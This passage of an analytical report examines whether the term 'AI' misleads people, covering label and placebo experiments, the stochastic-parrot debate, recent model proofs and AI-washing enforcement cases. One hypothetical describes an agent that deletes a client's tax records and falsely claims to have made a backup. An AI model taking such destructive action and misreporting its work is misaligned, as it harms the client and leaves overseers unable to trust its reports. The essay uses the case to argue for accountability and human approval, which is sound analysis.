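This is good evidence that a name can change behaviour, but "chatbot" also tells people what sort of program they are dealing with. Someone who discounts a chatbot's forecast of share prices may be making a sensible guess about what chatbots are good at. *AI Washing* (Leffrang and Mueller, 2023) found that changing the labels on algorithmic advisers changed how people described them but had little effect on how much of their advice people took. When the adviser was human, people took more advice if the label suggested more expertise.

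Some critics want companies to say "algorithm" or "statistical model" instead of "AI". If the aim is to make people more careful, these results suggest that the plainer terms may make them less careful.

### Expecting more from a product with AI in it

The best evidence for the critics comes from placebo experiments, in which researchers promise help from an AI that does not exist. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) asked 28 students to click on targets with an ordinary office mouse. Each student used the same mouse three times. The researchers presented it once as an ordinary mouse, once as a mouse with predictive AI that smoothed the cursor's path, and once as a mouse with AI that adjusted the path to the student's heart rate and sweat. To make the false claims believable, they staged a connection error and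 used a fake sensor for the left hand.

Before each round, the students predicted how well they would do compared with the other versions, on a scale from 1 (worse) to 7 (better). The average was 3.6 for the plain mouse and about 5.6 for both supposed AI versions. Their performance hardly changed. The researchers scored the difficulty of each click as log₂(2D/W), where D is the distance to the target and W is its width, and divided that by the time taken. The students scored 5.54 bits per second with the plain mouse, and 5.57 and 5.60 with the supposed AI versions. Their ratings of workload and usability did not differ reliably either, though in interviews several called the predictive version "smoother" or "faster", and nobody suspected a trick.

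Von Felten and colleagues' experiment does not quite support their conclusion that the AI label alone changes how people see a familiar product. The mouse without the AI label also came with no promise of help, and students might have been just as hopeful about a mouse with "motion-smoothing software". To isolate the effect of the word, the researchers would have needed a version that promised the same help without mentioning AI.

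Expectations may matter most when people are shopping, since they usually pay for a product before they have used it for long. Even if buyers later rate the mouse fairly, the seller already has their money. The finding therefore supports a complaint about false advertising better than a complaint that the word "AI" permanently distorts people's judgement.

People also seem to have high expectations of AI. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) had 64 people without a computing background identify letters that flashed on a screen, with a fake AI switched "on" for half of the trials. They told one group that the system had improved earlier users' performance, and the other that it had worsened performance, raised stress and was "unreliable" and "risky". Both groups expected to do better with it on, and a second study with 95 people online again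 found that the negative description did not lower expectations. Participants also took in information somewhat faster when they believed the AI was running. By contrast, in an earlier experiment with word puzzles, *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch and colleagues (2022) found that a fake AI raised people's ratings of their own performance but did not change their error rate.

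As in the mouse experiment, Kloft and colleagues never offered anyone an adaptive system under another name. This gap weakens any argument from their result that the label should be dropped because a warning apparently does not cancel its effect.

### Descriptions with human verbs

Inie and colleagues tested whether describing a product in human-like language changes how people judge it. They invented 16 products in eight pairs, such as two legal advisers or two shopping assistants, and wrote two short pitches for each, one with human-like language (the product "knows" or "decides" things) and one without. Each of the 954 participants saw one product from a pair described in human-like language and the other in plain language, and chose the one they would trust more or expect to give better output. The result was mostly negative, and it is more persuasive because one of the researchers, Bender,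 opposes the term "AI".

People chose the products with human-like wording about half the time, and they would have chosen them clearly more often if the wording had made them more trusting. When they thought of using the product themselves, they chose the human-like pitch 2,544 times and the plain one 2,441 times (51% to 49%), a difference that could be due to chance. The split was almost the same when they judged which product would give its users better output.

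The exceptions were recommendation systems and personal assistants, where people leaned towards the human-like pitches, and the two legal advisers, where they leaned towards the human-like pitch for one and preferred the plain pitch for the other. With so many products, a few differences would appear by chance. But people favoured the human-like pitches for personal assistants in both rounds of the study, which used different kinds of human-like wording, so that preference may be real.

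Some people misunderstood the plain versions. One pitch replaced "powered by artificial intelligence" with "powered by automatic pattern matching", and a participant wrote that they trusted that product with data "more than any AI". Another thought a legal adviser was probably more accurate because it "doesn't use neural networks", when the pitch had only renamed them "weighted networks". These are single comments, and Inie and colleagues did not count how many people made this mistake. Still, they show that a more technical description can mislead readers who don't recognise it as the thing they already distrust.

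The largest recent test, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), covers a wider range of opinions. It surveyed 815 Americans before and after they read seven or eight pages of articles. Four groups read about either large language models or recommendation systems, in either human-like or plain language. For example, people given the human-like version read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while people given the plain version read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers gave a fifth group unedited articles warning of catastrophe from AI, to check whether a single sitting could change anyone's mind at all.

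The team analysed the answers with Bayes factors. An ordinary significance test can fail to find an effect, but it cannot show that the effect is absent. A Bayes factor compares two explanations:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if the wording has an effect ÷ probability of the data if it has none

A result of 5 means that the data are five times as probable if there is an effect as if there is none. A result of one-fifth means the reverse, and a result near 1 provides little evidence either way. The result depends partly on how large an effect the researchers thought plausible beforehand, so they repeated the analysis assuming smaller and larger effects and got broadly the same results.

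| Question | Human-like compared with plain wording | After reading warnings of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI good or bad for society? | Evidence of no difference | More negative (Bayes factor 147,324) |
| Can testing make AI safe? | Evidence of no difference | Less confident (36.87) |
| Will humans lose control of AI? | Evidence of no difference | Inconclusive |
| Will AI replace human work? (six questions combined) | Evidence of no difference | Evidence of little or no change |
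| Will AI be as good as doctors in 10–20 years? | Evidence of no difference | Inconclusive |
| Will AI be as good as teachers in 10–20 years? | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Is the user or the developer to blame for harm? | Evidence of no difference | Evidence of little or no change |
| Is the AI itself to blame for harm? | Evidence of no difference | Inconclusive |

The middle column combines language models with recommendation systems, and 12 of the 13 measures favoured no difference. For language models alone, which matter most in a dispute about frontier companies, only seven did. The question about doctors was inconclusive, and the one about teachers gave weak evidence that the wording had an effect. These two questions come closest to measuring whether people overrate the technology. One weak result out of 13 could easily be chance, but Hou and colleagues have not ruled out a small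 effect on the questions where critics would most expect one.

The warnings clearly changed some opinions, but part of the shift on safety testing could come from the survey questions. The questions on that topic were different before and after the reading, and their order was the same for everyone. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between human-like and plain wording, because both groups answered the same surveys.

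Hou and colleagues also asked people to describe a picture of someone using a chatbot, to see whether they would pick up human-like language from what they had read. They found weak evidence that the two styles made no difference. People did use more human-like language after the warnings, with a Bayes factor of 2.7. The researchers call that strong evidence, but elsewhere they call 2.9 weak, and "weak" seems right for both.

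Both styles kept the word "AI", so this experiment cannot show what would happen if the articles dropped it.

### Chatbots that seem human

People need very little encouragement to see a mind at work. Freire and colleagues cite a classic film of moving triangles and circles, which viewers described as a story of pursuit, fear and escape even though nobody had called the shapes intelligent. A chatbot's fluent sentences suggest a mind much more strongly than moving shapes do.

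Design can also change what people do with a chatbot's advice. In an experiment described in a psychology magazine, In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI*, some participants saw only a number that the chatbot recommended, while others got an explanation or could ask for one. Both the explanations and the chance to interact made people give the advice more weight. They gave it less weight when the explanation suggested that the advice might be poor, so they were not simply charmed. A company could produce all of this without using the term "AI" once. (The harm that human-like chatbots may do comes under "Who is harmed by how the systems are built and used?")

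### The critics' reply

Critics can reasonably object that experiments on names and descriptions don't reproduce the effect of years of headlines, advertisements and films. People who join a study have already met the idea of thinking machines so often that an hour of reading careful prose can hardly undo it. Both groups may then give the same answers because both already overrate AI. *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that the media have largely let companies choose the terms of the debate. If so, researchers would struggle to find an unaffected comparison group.

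Language that describes AI systems as if they were people is becoming more common, even among experts. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, used a program that flags sentences in which "he" or "she" would fit a system better than "it". Among computer-science abstracts that mention language models, the share with at least one flagged sentence rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024. In research on language technology, papers about ethics had some of the highest rates.

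Critics can add that small effects matter when a message reaches a whole population. A shift too small to detect among 815 people could still change an election or a budget. The studies also tested students and paid survey-takers, not the people whose mistakes matter most, such as those who decide whether a police force buys face-matching software or a pension fund buys shares in an AI company. An official may read little beyond the sales pitch, and an investor may care less about what a product does than about what other investors will believe. EPIC's claim about subconscious influence is also hard to test by asking people for their opinions, though studies of whether people follow advice partly avoid this problem.

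All of this is reasonable, and Hou and colleagues concede much of it. But it explains how the wording could mislead people despite the experiments, and isn't evidence that it does. People who have heard the word "AI" for years have also seen the products for years, and someone who has watched a chatbot write working code has a reason to be impressed apart from the label. Researchers could separate the effect of the word from that of the products more directly by giving purchasing officials the same tender with and without the word "AI", or by following readers of a newspaper that changes its house style. So far, nobody has shown that the word misleads investors and officials, though critics can fairly say that it may.

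## Does it matter whether the systems really understand?

Some critics think people misjudge chatbots because a language model only manipulates the forms of words, while its users supply the meaning. This criticism has little to do with the word "AI". It combines a thesis about meaning with a prediction that the software will fail at certain tasks. The prediction had proved wrong by late 2026, but the thesis remains open. Most complaints about the companies' conduct don't depend on either the thesis or the prediction.

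### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020) make the argument with a story in *Climbing towards NLU*, a paper on natural language understanding. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

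Small talk goes well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for B's thoughts. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope, so it sends the kind of praise B used to send, and A accepts it. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks. A begs for help making a weapon, but the octopus has nothing useful to say.

Bender and Koller define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is a relation between expressions and the purposes people use them for:

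M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller define understanding an expression as working out the communicative intent behind it. For example, someone who says "Open the window!" wants a real window opened. Text gives a system the expressions but not the intents, so they conclude that a system trained only on text cannot learn which expressions go with which intents, however much text it gets.

They also made predictions about what language models could not do. They gave the bear problem to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and one of its answers was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. When they asked it to complete "Three plus five equals", its answers included seven, six and ten. They argued that this sum was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

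### Parrots and the ELIZA effect

The argument's best-known phrase, "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by probability), comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021). They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how those forms combine in its training data, without reference to meaning. They had some evidence from tests. BERT, an early Google model, fell to the level of guessing on one reading test when researchers removed accidental clues from it.

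Bender still held this view in 2026. She accepts that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are more complex than ELIZA, Weizenbaum's 1966 chatbot, but says that fundamentally they too only manipulate linguistic form. She says users get a different impression because of the ELIZA effect, the human tendency to credit a computer with understanding when it produces fluent language. ELIZA had this effect on professionals as well as Weizenbaum's secretary, and some psychologists talked excitedly about using the program to make psychotherapy more widely available. In the octopus story, A makes the same mistake when she finds sense in the replies because she assumes B wrote them.

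The ELIZA effect shows that people's impressions of a chatbot are poor evidence that it understands, but not that those impressions are false, because people would have the same impressions if it did understand. Critics therefore need evidence of what the systems can and cannot do.

### A thesis and a prediction

The philosopher John Searle had made a similar argument in 1980 without predicting any failure. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese answering questions in Chinese by following rules in books. To people outside, the answers look like those of a fluent speaker. Since Searle assumes perfect answers, no test score could prove him wrong.

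Bender and Koller went further and argued that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, because it could not connect its words to the world. This prediction made their argument more useful to anyone deciding whether to rely on the software, but it also meant that test results could refute it.

They noticed one possible exception. If a program trained only on separate texts in two languages learned to translate as well as one trained on matched translations, they wrote, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They suggested that accurate translation might then not require understanding. But if critics can say this about translation, they can say it about any other task, and they can no longer argue that a system will fail at a task because it lacks understanding.

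### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematics is a good test because a program can check a proof regardless of how convincing it sounds. Lean is a language for writing proofs so precisely that a computer can check whether each step follows. People still have to make sure that the statement in Lean matches the problem they care about, but they don't have to guess what a vague step was meant to say.

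On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, and a Lean version followed the next day. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, explains that Christopher Sogge proposed the conjecture in 1991 to describe how waves behave as they focus. Waves can focus very strongly only briefly, so at a typical moment they are much less concentrated than in the worst case. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The new proof covers every dimension, and the key to it is a newly constructed auxiliary equation. It also settles the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture.

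Another result in the same announcement is even harder to explain as parroting. The exponential time hypothesis is about how long a computer needs to find out whether a logical formula can be true. Researchers widely believed it, and hundreds of papers took it as a premise. OpenAI's system proved it false, again with a proof checked in Lean. If the system had repeated the most common opinion in its training text, it would have supported the hypothesis.

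OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in six papers dated 4 December. The conjecture says that any space with the same overall shape as the four-dimensional sphere also has the same smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the proof checker Lean accepted one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture, and that OpenAI also argues in the papers that there are infinitely many.

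Such results also come from programs that weren't built for mathematics. In May, a general-purpose model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. OpenAI says it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or aimed it at that problem in particular.

There is also evidence from cryptography. In July, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack.

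Bender could reply that a company can generate an enormous amount of text and keep whatever passes the check. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's work on the equations of fluid motion used about 10,000 agents and cost "millions of dollars". That matters to a customer who expects similar results from a cheap subscription. But haphazard stitching would almost never produce a long proof without a gap, however many times someone repeated it, so Bender would still have to credit the models with a very good way of choosing what to try.

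A correct proof can also fail to help people understand the result. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that one OpenAI paper spends pages on routine preparation and then introduces its central idea as if it were obvious. He writes that the Lean proof gives him no understanding. OpenAI's own *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "raw research data". Yuen's complaint about how OpenAI presents its results is reasonable, but it concerns what readers understand and doesn't make the proofs less correct.

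### Where the models still fail

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers arranged the questions in 136 families of four close variants and ran each question six times.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then asked how often a model would get all four variants right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. By that measure, the five models averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

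The second measure is very strict. For each question, it takes the chance that four answers picked at random from the six are all correct:

chance = (ways to pick 4 of the correct answers) ÷ (ways to pick 4 of all 6 answers)

If all six answers are correct, the chance is 1. If five are correct, it is 5 ÷ 15, or one-third. The family's score is the product of its four chances, so a model that gets 23 of the 24 answers right can score only one-third for that family. A customer who needs the same routine job done correctly every time has good reason to want a measure like this.

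The models' mistakes give the parrot argument some support. In 8% of the wrong answers, a model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle instead of the altered one. But 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, mostly from misjudging positions and directions or miscounting objects. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also reports consistent failures on visual tasks that are easy for people. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which included tasks such as counting shapes and regions, the best model solved 10.6% of the problems in July, while three people averaged 96.1%. Companies have since replaced the models in that test with better ones.

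Bender and Koller suggested that a model trained on text could not count the jumping dogs in a photograph. The counting errors in Humanity's First Exam don't clearly confirm this prediction, because more than half of them were near misses. A model that counts three mugs instead of four has connected the word "mug" with the right kind of object and then miscounted. Failing one question was also only a weak sign that a model would fail its close variants, which suggests unreliability more than a missing ability.

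People make mistakes on these questions too. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of four people had solved and at least one model had got wrong. Human testers still answered the original question in each family correctly only 90.8% of the time. Nobody asked the testers for 16 correct answers in a row, so their score is not comparable with scores on the stricter measure.

### What is left of the thesis

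The proofs and the HAWK attack refute the argument that a model cannot do the task because it predicts text. They do not show that the models understand anything in Searle's sense, because he accepted from the beginning that a system could perform well without understanding.

Bender and Koller's thesis is harder to apply to current products. They exempted systems that learn from more than form, such as text paired with photographs or records of whether a conversation succeeded. They also conceded that a system might learn some meaning from computer code, because programmers often include tests that pair an input with the correct output. But Bender and Koller thought developers would have to equip the system to interpret those tests. Frontier AI companies train their models on text, pictures and people's ratings of answers. The 2020 argument doesn't establish that these models only manipulate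 form, so Bender needs another argument to make that claim in 2026.

Whether the models understand depends partly on what "understand" means. If it means working out what someone wants and doing it, there is a good case that a model that proves a conjecture it is given has some understanding. A proof is not evidence either way if understanding requires a conscious grasp of the words. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once joked that he was a stochastic parrot "and so r u", but the joke is not evidence that people and models work alike.

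### One harmful act, two assumptions

Suppose an accounting firm tells an agent to free up storage space. The agent deletes a client's tax records and reports that it has made a backup, although no backup exists.

If the agent understood what it was doing, then it recognised the records as important, deleted them anyway and lied about the backup. The client would want to know whether the developer had tested for destructive actions and false reports, what it had found, and whether it had warned its customers. The client would also ask why the accounting firm let software delete the only copy without anyone's approval.

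Now assume that the agent only produced likely sequences of words and commands. "Lied" is then the wrong word, but the report misled the firm just as badly and the records are still gone. The client has the same questions for the same two companies. Neither assumption excuses the developer. If the agent understood nothing, the developer should have been wary of selling it for unsupervised work. If the agent understood and deleted the records anyway, it needed tighter controls. Requiring a person to approve every deletion would have prevented the loss in either case.

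Real complaints also don't depend on whether the system understands. Bender, Gebru and colleagues describe how Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, as "attack them" in Hebrew. He would have the same grievance if the translator had understood Arabic and made a slip. The question for the police is whether anyone who read Arabic checked the post before they arrested him.

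The mathematicians' complaints about OpenAI do not depend on whether its systems understand, either. Axios reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University questioned whether the company had rushed into a line of research after learning of it from his work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. The answer depends on what OpenAI's staff knew and when. *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* objects that a passage in one of the company's manuscripts closely resembles a ten-year-old paper that the manuscript does not cite. OpenAI should have cited the paper if the model copied the passage, and should have looked for earlier work before publishing even if the model worked it out independently.

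Understanding matters to some complaints, such as an objection to a company's claim that its chatbot understands its customers. Anyone who asks whether people can wrong the software also needs to know what, if anything, goes on inside it. But critics of a company's safety tests, use of books or treatment of workers don't need to settle whether the systems understand.

### Can the systems be both useless and dangerous?

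Critics sometimes say both that the systems do not work and that they threaten jobs and security. If "do not work" means that the software can do nothing of value, that claim conflicts with the mathematical results and is hard to reconcile with a warning that the software will do most jobs better than people.

The claims are consistent if the critic means that the systems are unreliable and employers may use them anyway. A manager may believe the advertising, or may accept worse work because it costs less. Bender gives the example of translators, many of whom were offered less of their usual work after ChatGPT came out. Some were instead offered lower-paid work correcting machine translations. She says this work is not easier than translating from scratch by enough to match the cut in pay. The translators lose income even if the software translates badly, and readers may get worse translations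 too.

This version of the complaint needs its own evidence. If employers are replacing good workers with poor software, quality should fall, or the remaining staff should spend more time correcting mistakes. If neither happens, the workers may still deserve help, but the critic should stop telling them that the software can't do their jobs. (Scores on paid work and the record of forecasts belong under "Do the companies exaggerate what their systems can do?")

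A hospital needs the right result every time, but an attacker who can make many attempts may need only one success, so unreliable software can still threaten security. In Humanity's First Exam, OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna model had a 98.5% chance of getting at least one answer right in 16 tries across a family of questions, but only a 25.6% chance of getting all 16 right. The questions had nothing to do with hacking, but the same arithmetic applies to it. A working attack on a signature scheme like HAWK is dangerous even if the model that found it failed many times first. Some misuse does not require correct answers. Bender, Gebru and colleagues warned in 2021 that extremists could fill message boards with generated posts to make recruits feel that many people agreed with them.

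A critic can say without contradiction that a model is too unreliable to manage a hospital's records but capable enough to help someone break into them.

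## When is a complaint about a word also a complaint about conduct?

A court can decide whether the word "AI" misled a particular buyer without knowing whether it misleads people in general. The court asks what the seller promised, whether the promise was true and whether it mattered to the buyer. In such a case, a complaint about the word is also a complaint about the seller's conduct. Disputes over "open source", "AGI" and "safety" can also be about conduct, because money or legal rights sometimes depend on those words.

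### AI washing

AI washing means selling a product or shares with false claims about the AI in it. American agencies pursue it under ordinary rules against deception. *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026), a guide by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, explains that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people and would matter to their decision to buy. The seller also needs a reasonable basis for any objective claim when making it, so an unsupported claim can break the law even if nobody proves it false. "Our software takes 95% of orders without human help" is specific enough to test, while "the smartest assistant ever" is probably too vague.

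Investors have similar protection. A company may not raise money with an untrue or misleading statement about something a reasonable investor would consider important. Under one of the main provisions, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, only has to show the company was negligent.

Presto Automation sold a voice system for drive-throughs. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, it told investors that the product eliminated human order taking. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), at restaurants that used Presto's own technology, software turned the customer's speech into text, and workers in places such as the Philippines and India read the text and entered the order. People entered every order in the first version and about 70% of orders in a more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June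 2023.

Presto also reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%, but it counted only interventions by restaurant staff, so an order typed in by a worker in the Philippines could count as automatic. This is strategic polysemy, and there is written evidence that Presto knew about the second meaning. In January 2023 one executive objected that the company was advertising its accuracy to investors "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work". An analyst who followed the shares had taken the figures to mean that no human was involved. The analyst learned how much the system depended on people only from a filing that November, after the SEC had started to investigate.

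Presto raised about $49.8 million from investors in a private share sale in September 2022 and another $9.5 million the following May. The SEC ordered it to stop breaking the law but did not fine it, after considering its poor finances and its cooperation. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The accusations against Albert Saniger, who founded the shopping app Nate, are more serious. Nate promised to complete a purchase on any shop's website after a single tap. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, April 2025) alleges that Saniger told investors the app worked "without human intervention", when its automation rate was effectively zero and hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre placed the orders by hand. Saniger allegedly restricted access to the internal dashboard that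 showed the rate, telling employees it was a trade secret, and raised more than $40 million.

The SEC also filed a civil case. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), the SEC alleges that Saniger claimed automation rates above 90% and had engineers stand by during demonstrations to complete the test purchases. Saniger is presumed innocent unless a court finds otherwise.

The complaints against Presto and Nate pass the replacement test, as the one about Amazon's shops did, because the falsehood was about who did the work. The word "AI" was more central to two SEC cases from 2024. The investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions agreed to pay $400,000 in total over allegedly false statements that they used AI to choose investments, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

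### Who ends up in court?

In 2023 Cox Media Group, an American media company, began selling small businesses an advertising service called Active Listening. It said AI picked up relevant conversations through phones and other smart devices, and that the people overheard had agreed to this. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data, and that Cox and two smaller firms had bought email lists from data brokers and resold them at a large markup. The FTC said the service would also have broken the law if it had worked as advertised, because clicking through an app's compulsory terms is not real consent to eavesdropping at home.

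The FTC (2026) made its orders against the three firms final in August 2026. The firms must pay $930,000 in total, which the FTC intends to use to refund Cox's customers. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026) reports that the orders last 20 years and that none of the firms admitted wrongdoing.

This is the FTC's thirteenth AI-washing case since 2024, according to DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) and Troutman Pepper Locke, which gave the same number in late August. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, writes that the FTC began more than a dozen such cases in 2025 alone, but DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026) lists only three between April 2025 and early February 2026, so 13 in all is the safer figure. In seven of the latest eight cases,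 the seller was addressing other businesses, which suggests that commercial buyers need protection too.

Customers may not get their money back even when a regulator wins a case. The start-up Air AI sold coaching and "conversational AI" that could supposedly replace customer-service staff, and it promised large earnings. The FTC alleged that customers lost about $19 million. CFO Dive reports that a court order set an $18 million judgment, but the owners could not pay it and will hand over $50,000 instead (about a quarter of a cent per dollar of the alleged losses).

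None of the defendants in these cases trains frontier models. The simplest explanation is that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, so nobody can say that a secret call centre writes the answers. The frontier companies' boldest statements are also often forecasts, which are harder to prove false than a claim about last month's orders. But agencies may find it easier to pursue small companies that settle, so the lack of cases against large companies is not evidence that they are honest. *The FTC Has Launched a Major Investigation Into Top AI Firms* (Bolt, 2026) reports that the FTC has also opened an inquiry into leading AI firms, which is discussed under "What do outside checks and incidents show about safety practice?".

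The SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, said on 30 October 2026 that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures to make sure investors know the risks. Prentice (2026), in *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*, connects this with fears of a bubble and of circular deals, in which, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI developer that spends the money on its chips. Prentice reports no accusation against a particular company. If the SEC brought a case over such deals, it would probably concern revenue and risk, and the word "AI" might hardly come up.

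A company can also get into trouble by advertising real AI too early. In May 2026, Apple agreed to a proposed $250 million settlement with buyers of certain iPhones, who said it had advertised AI features that were missing or severely limited when the phones went on sale. The case involves roughly 37 million phones, according to Troutman Pepper Locke, and eligible buyers could receive $25 to $95 per phone. A frontier company that announced an agent months before it worked could face the same complaint.

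### "Open source" and "open weight"

The licence of an open-weight model may limit what people do with it, but a developer who calls a model "open source" promises more. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the usual definition for software, published one for AI in October 2024. Under that definition, people must be free to use, study, change and share the system for any purpose. They must also get the weights, the code to train and run it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

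Meta called its Llama models open source for years, and the Initiative objected. The Llama licence requires a company to ask Meta for separate permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model. Meta also restricts how the models can be used and, with Llama 4, gave companies based in the European Union no rights over the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. These terms conflict with the freedom to use the system for any purpose. Meta replied that there is no single definition of open-source AI and that older definitions, written for software, do not suit today's models.

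Meta has a point, since developers disagree about what the "source" of a model is. Some free-software advocates think the Initiative asked for too little because it does not require the release of training data. The limit of 700 million users affects only a few of Meta's largest rivals, but the European exclusion could cost an ordinary company money. A developer in Lyon who read "open source", built a product on Llama 4 and checked the licence afterwards would have to replace the model.

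The label "open source" also has legal value in Europe. The EU AI Act excuses suppliers of open-source general-purpose models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and from giving information to companies that build on the model. The Act does not use the Open Source Initiative's definition.

| Requirement | Open Source Initiative | EU AI Act exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Available | Public |
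| Training code | Available | Not required |
| Training data | Detailed information, but not necessarily the data | A public summary, which other suppliers must also publish |
| Licence | Any use, change and sharing | Use, change and sharing, with no limit on the number of users, according to 2025 guidelines from the European Commission |

DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, suits the European exemption because DeepSeek let anyone use the weights under a very permissive licence. But it falls short of the Initiative's definition because DeepSeek did not publish its full training code or detailed information about its data. Llama meets neither standard because of its user limit.

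The exemption is worth less to the largest developers, because it does not cover models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate is:

training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × number of training tokens

DeepSeek built R1 on a model that it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), using 37 billion parameters for each token. These figures imply about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations in training, a third of the threshold. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ for the largest Llama 3.1 model, nearly four times the threshold, so even a perfect open-source licence would not have excused Meta from those two duties. A critic who accuses a company of using the label to avoid regulation should first check whether the model was below the threshold.

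### "AGI" in a contract

For nearly seven years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended partly on the meaning of "AGI". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement to 2019, when Microsoft invested and OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to AGI, and OpenAI later said its own board would decide when the company had reached it.

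OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is reasonable as a description of an ambition, but it is a poor contract term because it doesn't specify which jobs count, how good the humans are, or whether the system has to do the work or only pass tests of it. OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early, since doing so would free it from its obligations to Microsoft, and Microsoft had a reason to deny that AGI had been reached.

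In 2023 Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed that OpenAI would have AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The Information, a technology news site, described documents containing this definition in December 2024, but the companies had not published the agreement. If the report is right, a system that sold very well might have counted as AGI even if a more capable one that OpenAI gave away did not. OpenAI would also have been using "AGI" in public to mean a machine's abilities and in private to mean a sum of money. The public could fairly complain about that, but Microsoft knew the definition it had agreed to.

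Until October 2025, OpenAI's board alone could decide whether the company had reached AGI. OpenAI and Microsoft then agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration. Less depended on the decision by then, because Microsoft had secured rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that came after AGI. But the panel's verdict could still end Microsoft's exclusive rights, and could end its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods before that access expired in 2030.

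The companies dropped the word in April 2026. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced, Microsoft's licence runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison infers from that phrase that the clause is no longer in force, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that it is gone.

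Nobody ever triggered the AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, so neither company lost anything by it. But while the clause was in force, the term "AGI" had contractual consequences, which critics who dismissed it as empty marketing overlooked. Replacing "AGI" with "this software" would have removed the condition for ending Microsoft's rights. Now that the clause is gone, an announcement that OpenAI had reached AGI would be a claim about its products, and critics could judge that claim by what the products do.

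### "Safety" as a label

Companies can also describe work as safety work when it mainly makes their models more capable. Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues called this "safetywashing" in a 2024 paper of that name and proposed a way to detect it.

They first collected the scores of dozens of models on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and similar abilities. They then combined them into one number for each model:

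capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ

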